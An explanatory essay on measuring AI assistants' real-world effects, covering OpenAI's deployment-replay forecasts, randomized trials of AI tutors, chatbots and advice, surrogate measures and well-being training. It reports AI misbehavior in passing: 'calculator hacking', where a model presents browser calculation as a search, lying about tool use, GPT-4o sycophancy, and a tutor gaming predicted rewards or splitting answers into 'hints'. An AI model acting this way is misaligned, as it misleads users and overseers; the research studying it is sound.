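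The researchers take a recent ChatGPT conversation, remove the assistant's reply and everything after it, and have the new model write a reply instead. An AI grader checks the reply for known kinds of misbehavior, and a separate automated search looks for new ones. The share of replies that show misbehavior is the predicted rate for the new model. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to the model's real conversations and compare the rates. Because the test conversations are real, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and such clues can change how a model behaves.

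The researchers applied the method to several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The other predictions were retrospective. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15.

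The replays were especially good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases where a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 7 times, about what chance would produce.

Assuming that rates of misbehavior would stay the same was a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the main statistical test showed no overall advantage. The replays did better where rates changed substantially, and were more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases. A company most wants to know about these cases, but it can't identify them beforehand.

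The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real ChatGPT, which engineers may be able to reduce. Although the method underestimated the rate for GPT-5.4, it would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared.

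Outside researchers can use the method with public data to get useful estimates without access to the company's records. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. For AI agents, replays also need realistic tools and files, so OpenAI used another AI model to simulate them. A model used to classify runs as real or simulated did no better than chance.

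The method would probably have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which appeared in ordinary conversations, if a grader had been looking for it. It cannot detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it tests only one reply. When Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that could distort someone's view of reality, they found that most became worse as they went on, with users building on each confirmation. A more flattering model would lead users to write different messages later, which the old conversation does not contain. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns, but they were predicting misbehavior that a grader could identify in a single reply.

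### What the record of failures leaves out

Some effects appear only across many conversations. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the example that a user's single mention of depressive thoughts may not mean much, but a growing number over several weeks may be a warning sign. They argue that people's habits, skills and beliefs can change just as gradually, and that researchers need to measure the people as well as the text. An AI helper could summarize a year of one pupil's conversations with the tutor, but the company would have to collect them first. To find out whether the tutor had caused a change, the company would also need to know how similar pupils did without it.

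Published failures are a biased sample of what goes wrong. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery and complain about it the same day. Pupils who slowly lose the ability to work alone have nothing obvious to report, and their teachers may blame the syllabus. Few cases of slow harm have been published, which may mean that it is rare or that few people have been in a position to notice it.

Case reports also leave out the harms that testing prevented. Suppose one company develops 100 harmful updates and its reviewers stop 95, while another develops 10 and its reviewers stop 5. The public sees five failures from each, although the first company's reviewers caught 95 percent and the second's caught half. The reported failures are real, but nobody can calculate from them how well evaluation works or how much AI helpers improve it.

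Companies could record what reviewers predicted for every model, including those that caused no trouble. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing such predictions together with the rates measured after release. With enough releases, outsiders could see how often warnings came true and how often reviewers missed a problem. This would not work for a warning that stopped a release, because nobody would use the model. To check such a warning, a company would have to give the model to a small group of volunteers who knew the risk and compare them with people who did not use it.

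## Trials that follow users over time

Randomized trials provide the comparison that records of real conversations lack. They assign people to systems at random, so a later difference between large groups probably comes from the system. Several trials have measured how people did with an AI at first and what happened to them afterwards. One closely resembles the example of the tutor that does too much of the pupils' thinking.

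### An exam without the tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. A scientific journal published a later version in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

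The researchers varied only what classes could use during the practice period. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others could also chat with "GPT Base", OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short instruction to help the pupil solve the problem. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with longer instructions. These contained the correct solution and common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and told the model to give hints but never the full answer.

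Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of the classes without AI gives these results, out of 100:

| | Practice, with any AI help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The exam loss is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the same size as the 3-mark loss in the earlier example of a harmful tutor. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no measurable difference to exam scores, although a loss of 3 points or a gain of 2 would also fit the data.

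Pupils who had used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. If the company had asked pupils to rate their own learning, their answers would not have shown the loss.

GPT Base gave correct answers only 51 percent of the time, but confusion over its mistakes may not explain the harm, because its logical errors lowered practice scores without clearly affecting scores on the matching exam problems. Pupils sent it fewer messages than they sent GPT Tutor, and most often they just asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were copying. If so, a more accurate model would not remove the harm, since its answers would be just as easy to copy.

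The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so the harm was hidden more than delayed. The researchers found it by taking the tutor away, which a company could do before release. They did not measure whether the harm lasted to the end of the year. The pupils might have caught up when they revised, or fallen further behind as later topics built on earlier ones.

Pupils also had a reason to copy, because the practice scores counted toward their grades. In other conditions, AI help has improved learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who received none. Help written by human tutors produced somewhat smaller gains, but the difference could be due to chance.

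*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier research, found no significant link between a study's length and the effect it measured. This is mildly reassuring about harms that develop slowly, but a pooled analysis can't reveal effects that take longer to appear than its longest study lasted.

AI can also affect pupils through their teachers. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports on a follow-up experiment by one of the same researchers, Alp Sungu, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. The draft has not yet been peer reviewed. Sungu suspects that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, which made the material worse. Someone rating a tutor's replies to pupils would not detect this effect.

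### Four weeks with a chatbot

The best-known trial of effects on people's social lives is by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

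Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence and loneliness among people who used a chatbot by voice than among those who used text, but the differences faded among people who used the chatbot more. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, they estimated that emotional dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the expressive voice than with text, on a scale from 1 to 5. Loneliness was 0.04 and 0.03 points lower, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 4. Heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people than heavy users of text.

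Adjusting for time creates another problem, because the type of chatbot influenced how long people talked. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day and people with text for 4.35. Comparing people who talked for the same amount of time therefore means comparing different kinds of people. A text user who talks for ten minutes a day may be unusually lonely, while an expressive-voice user who does so may just enjoy the voice. The adjustment loses the similarity that random assignment created between the original groups.

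People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than participants who had started at the same level. This correlation doesn't show that heavier use caused the differences. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonely and talk to the chatbot more for that reason. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable over the month, but nobody in the trial went without a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes.

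People given personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. A company training on these outcomes would have to decide how much loneliness to accept in return for less dependence.

### Advice that people followed

Following bad advice may harm a person long after the conversation, so it matters how often people act on what an AI tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied this at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a comparison group spent the time discussing hobbies with it. About 95 percent of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

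In the advice groups, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Right after the conversation, the advice groups felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on the study's combined well-being score. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which was well within chance. Between 6 and 8 percent of participants had developed clinically relevant signs of depression or anxiety by then, with about the same share in every group.

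The advice therefore had no detectable lasting harm or benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. The trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation were better or worse than none. It also provides little evidence about the most worrying cases, because each person had only one conversation and a filter removed potentially harmful messages. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one such message.

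This trial also shows that feedback given weeks later can be as misleading as an immediate rating if there is no comparison group. People who said they had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale, and their well-being had improved more. The same pattern appeared among people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Without that comparison, a company might conclude that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

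All of this relies on what people said they did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) observed actual decisions in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided about a donation after discussing it with an AI or another person, or without advice. They found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups, so people can be impressed by an adviser without changing their decision.

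Experienced evaluators may also expect more benefit than people get. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, counselors, fitness coaches and others who regularly give advice to compare replies to 50 posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Without knowing the source, the evaluators ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human reply. The AI's lead grew when they judged likely long-term benefit.

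Those rankings are foresight feedback, and nobody checked whether the people who wrote the posts became more disciplined. The British trial does not refute the rankings, because it compared AI advice with a chat about hobbies instead of with human advice. Human advice might also have had no lasting effect. To test the rankings, researchers would have to give some people the AI's advice and others the popular Reddit reply, then ask both groups months later how they were doing.

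### Five days with a personalized model

Companies increasingly let AI systems remember their users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this in a trial at Google DeepMind. Participants talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had no personal information, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and another received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The results cover the 992 people who finished.

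Personalization had few measurable effects. It did not make people feel closer to the model, regret sharing information more, or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test. Repeated use had more effect, since people in all three groups felt closer to the model and found it more useful as the days went on. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a four-week trial by Kirk and co-authors in which memory had no effect on emotional health but made people more likely to see the AI as a friend.

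After the first conversation, people with the questionnaire-based model were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary model, by 0.39 points. Their willingness then rose faster, by an extra 0.05 points per session, which would leave a gap of about 0.19 points after the fifth session, about half the initial difference, within a week. This analysis was exploratory, so the exact numbers may not hold up, but it shows how a one-day study can overstate a lasting difference.

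People who used the ordinary model or the one with memory also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The questionnaire group's comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. If the decline is real and continues, it could matter more than anything in the conversations. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and five days is too short to tell whether the change would last.

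### What the trials leave unmeasured

Mitchell and colleagues describe five controlled trials of chatbots, the longest lasting twelve weeks. Longer trials lose more participants, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods, but they lack a randomized comparison, and companies own most of them. Nobody has yet published a trial that could show how a general chatbot affects someone's skills or friendships over several years.

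Dropout can distort results badly. Suppose a tutor helps 700 of 1,000 pupils and harms 300, and the company surveys them a year later. If 30 percent of the pupils it helped reply but only 10 percent of those it harmed, the company receives 210 favorable answers and 30 unfavorable ones. It would conclude that the tutor had helped 88 percent of pupils, when the true figure is 70 percent. For this reason, the 95 percent response rate in the British trial is a major strength.

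Researchers could follow more people by having AI estimate loneliness or lost skill from what users write, instead of giving them questionnaires. Such estimates could miss a depressed person who never mentions feeling low. Mitchell and colleagues favor developing these measures but warn that they are only weak approximations unless researchers validate them.

People's goals also change. A pupil may want quick answers from the tutor in September and decide in March to study engineering, for which those answers were poor preparation. A trial that recorded the pupil's goals only in September would count the tutor as a success.

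### When an early measure can replace a late one

Developers can't wait years for every result, so they need surrogate measures, which are early measurements used in place of a later outcome. A measure that correlates with the later outcome can still be a poor surrogate. Pupils who do well in practice usually do well in exams, but GPT Base raised practice scores and lowered exam scores.

Let W indicate whether a pupil has the tutor, S the early measure, X the pupil's background and Y the June mark. The early measure can replace the June mark if

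P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

This means that once the company knows a pupil's early result and background, knowing whether the pupil had the tutor would not help it predict the June mark any better. The tutor's whole effect on the June mark must therefore show up in the early result.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to use this condition to estimate a late effect. The company first takes earlier pupils whose June marks it already has, and calculates the average June mark for each combination of early result and background:

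h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

This predicted mark is the surrogate index. The company then runs a short trial of the new tutor and compares the average index of the two groups:

Estimated effect = E[h(S, X) | tutor] − E[h(S, X) | no tutor]

The estimate also requires that the tutor is assigned at random and that early results predict June marks for the new pupils the same way they did for earlier pupils.

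For example, a trial of an AI tutor might compare pupils with similar backgrounds and use a January quiz, taken without AI, as the early measure. In past years, pupils who passed the quiz averaged 70 in June, and those who failed averaged 50. In the trial, 70 percent of pupils with the tutor pass the quiz, compared with 55 percent of those without it. The index is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64 with the tutor and 61 without it, so the tutor should raise June marks by 3 points.

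Suppose the tutor also leads pupils to revise less in the spring because they expect it to explain everything again. This lowers each pupil's June score by 5 points, whatever their quiz result.

| | Pass the January quiz | Predicted June mark | June mark if the condition holds | June mark with less revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 55% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Tutor | 70% | 64 | 64 | 59 |

The tutor lowers June marks by 2 points, although the index predicted a gain of 3. The company could see what went wrong in June, because pupils who had passed the quiz would average 65 with the tutor and 70 without it, but in January both cases look the same.

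The index can combine several early measures, which helps if they capture more of the ways the tutor affects pupils. In this example, adding the hours of revision in March would correct most of the error but delay the result by two months. Someone has to think of measuring revision, though, and an AI helper could assist by searching research on teaching for ways a tutor might affect June marks without affecting the quiz.

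Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training program in California. Employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years. This was a favorable case because the early and late measures were both of employment. A quiz without AI is similarly close to an exam without AI, so it is a better early measure than homework marks or pupils' ratings.

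### A surrogate that failed

Medicine has long used surrogate measures, and some were badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, with a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed in a preliminary phase, so the treatment had already succeeded by that early measure. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs could themselves cause fatal heart rhythms, and counting extra beats did not reveal this danger.

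Drug companies must test their products on patients before approval, but serious problems still emerge later. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them, or 32 percent, the regulator or manufacturer later took a significant safety step, such as withdrawing the drug or adding the most serious type of warning. The median time from approval to the first such step was 4.2 years.

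These steps vary in seriousness, and a new warning does not mean approving the drug was a mistake. Problems were about twice as common among drugs with accelerated approval, which often rests on surrogate measures, but these drugs differ from others in ways that could explain the difference. The study gives a sense of how much a strict system of trials can miss. Medicine also has an advantage over AI here, because a drug remains the same substance for decades, so evidence from its fourth year still applies in its tenth.

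### Training on later outcomes

Companies could improve training by using later outcomes to correct the ratings. If a trial shows that pupils learn less when the tutor gives the answer before they have tried the problem, the company can lower the reward for such replies, even if raters like them. Trials could also show which early signs critics should look for. Based on the Turkish experiment, a critic could look for conversations in which pupils mostly ask for the answer, a pattern visible in the first session.

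Such a correction has to describe the harmful behavior well. If the company penalizes complete solutions, the tutor could learn to split a solution into five "hints" that pupils copy one after another. After training, the company would need to repeat the exam without AI to find out whether pupils were learning more or the tutor had only changed its style.

A more ambitious approach would make long-term outcomes the goal of training. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking an AI why a romantic interest has not replied. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation, but a rater who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark it down.

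Anderson and colleagues describe three sources of feedback for such cases, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether it helps the user live with uncertainty. Researchers would first have to confirm that these qualities predict later outcomes. The second is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third is to wait and compare whole conversations by how they turned out, for example by how much regret people felt.

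A model that predicts outcomes can turn one distant result into frequent rewards. Suppose it predicts a pupil's June mark after every reply, and the prediction goes from 60 to 62 and then to 59. The two replies earn bonuses of +2 and −3. In general, a reply that takes the conversation from state s to state s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the predicted mark and γ, the weight on later rewards, is 1 here. The method, called potential-based shaping, sets Φ to zero at the end of the year, when the real mark arrives. All the bonuses then add up to minus the first prediction, whatever the tutor did in between. They help training find useful replies sooner without changing which behavior earns the most overall.

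This guarantee depends on the real June mark also counting as a reward. If the company can't wait for that mark and trains on the predictions alone, the tutor can earn more reward by raising the prediction than by teaching, as it could with a flawed simulator. The method also doesn't help if June marks are the wrong goal because, as Anderson and colleagues note, it addresses which replies deserve credit and leaves open what the system should aim for.

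Mitchell and colleagues also want to use long-term measures as rewards, including signs in users' writing that they have lost skills. That would make the weakness of such measures more serious, because a model rewarded when users write less about loneliness could learn to change the subject. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some measures, such as interviews or exams, out of training and using them only to check the results.

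### What it costs to wait

A trial that compares two complete tutors can't show which of their features made the difference. In the British advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues varied three features of the chatbot independently and tested all eight combinations, so every person in the advice groups helped to estimate the effect of each feature. A school trial could similarly vary whether the tutor gives hints, how long its replies are and how much it praises pupils. It could estimate all three average effects with about as many pupils as a trial of one feature would need.

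The model tested may also be outdated by the time a trial's results are published. The British trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the paper appeared in November 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5. A finding about one model's average effect may not apply to the next, but findings about how people use a tool should last longer. The Turkish pupils used GPT-4 in 2023, for example, but pupils can be tempted to copy a correct answer from any model.

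Some harm will happen before anyone can learn from it. The pupils who used GPT Base learned less of the material in those sessions, but extra lessons could probably repair that. A trial of an AI companion that might drive some users into isolation or delusion is much harder to justify. Ethics rules therefore push researchers toward short trials with strong safeguards, as in the British study, and these reveal the least about severe harm. When harm can't be undone, feedback can only protect future users, so developers have to rely on forecasts, small releases and the ability to halt them.

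### Whether companies should train for well-being

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. People trust a mentor or therapist partly because they will say things people don't want to hear, but ratings of single replies tend to reward agreement. Under the proposal, users could choose an assistant that does what they ask, one that thinks a problem through with them, or one that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

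People disagree about what well-being is, so a company that trains for it might impose its own view of a good life. Letting users choose the mode reduces this risk, though Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Follow-up questions about users' lives would also give companies very private information. The proposed surveys would be voluntary and collect as little as possible, but people who volunteer may differ from those who need the most help.

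Others think that companies can solve the problem through product design, without changing how they train models. The Turkish experiment gives this view some support, because GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model, and better instructions removed nearly all of the measured harm. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained to please users will keep undermining such instructions. The experiment's four sessions could not test that claim. GPT Tutor also needed teachers to write solutions and list common mistakes for every problem, which is impractical for an assistant that answers questions about anything.

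The evidence for training on well-being itself is still thin. The British trial found no lasting disadvantage from AI advice compared with a chat about hobbies, although Anderson and colleagues cite it as a sign that current assistants fail their users. None of the trials described here trained a model on long-term outcomes and tested whether its users did better. A company could begin with tutoring, where an exam taken without AI measures part of the goal within a day. It could train one AI tutor on pupils' ratings and another on exam results, then compare their pupils again at the end of the school year.
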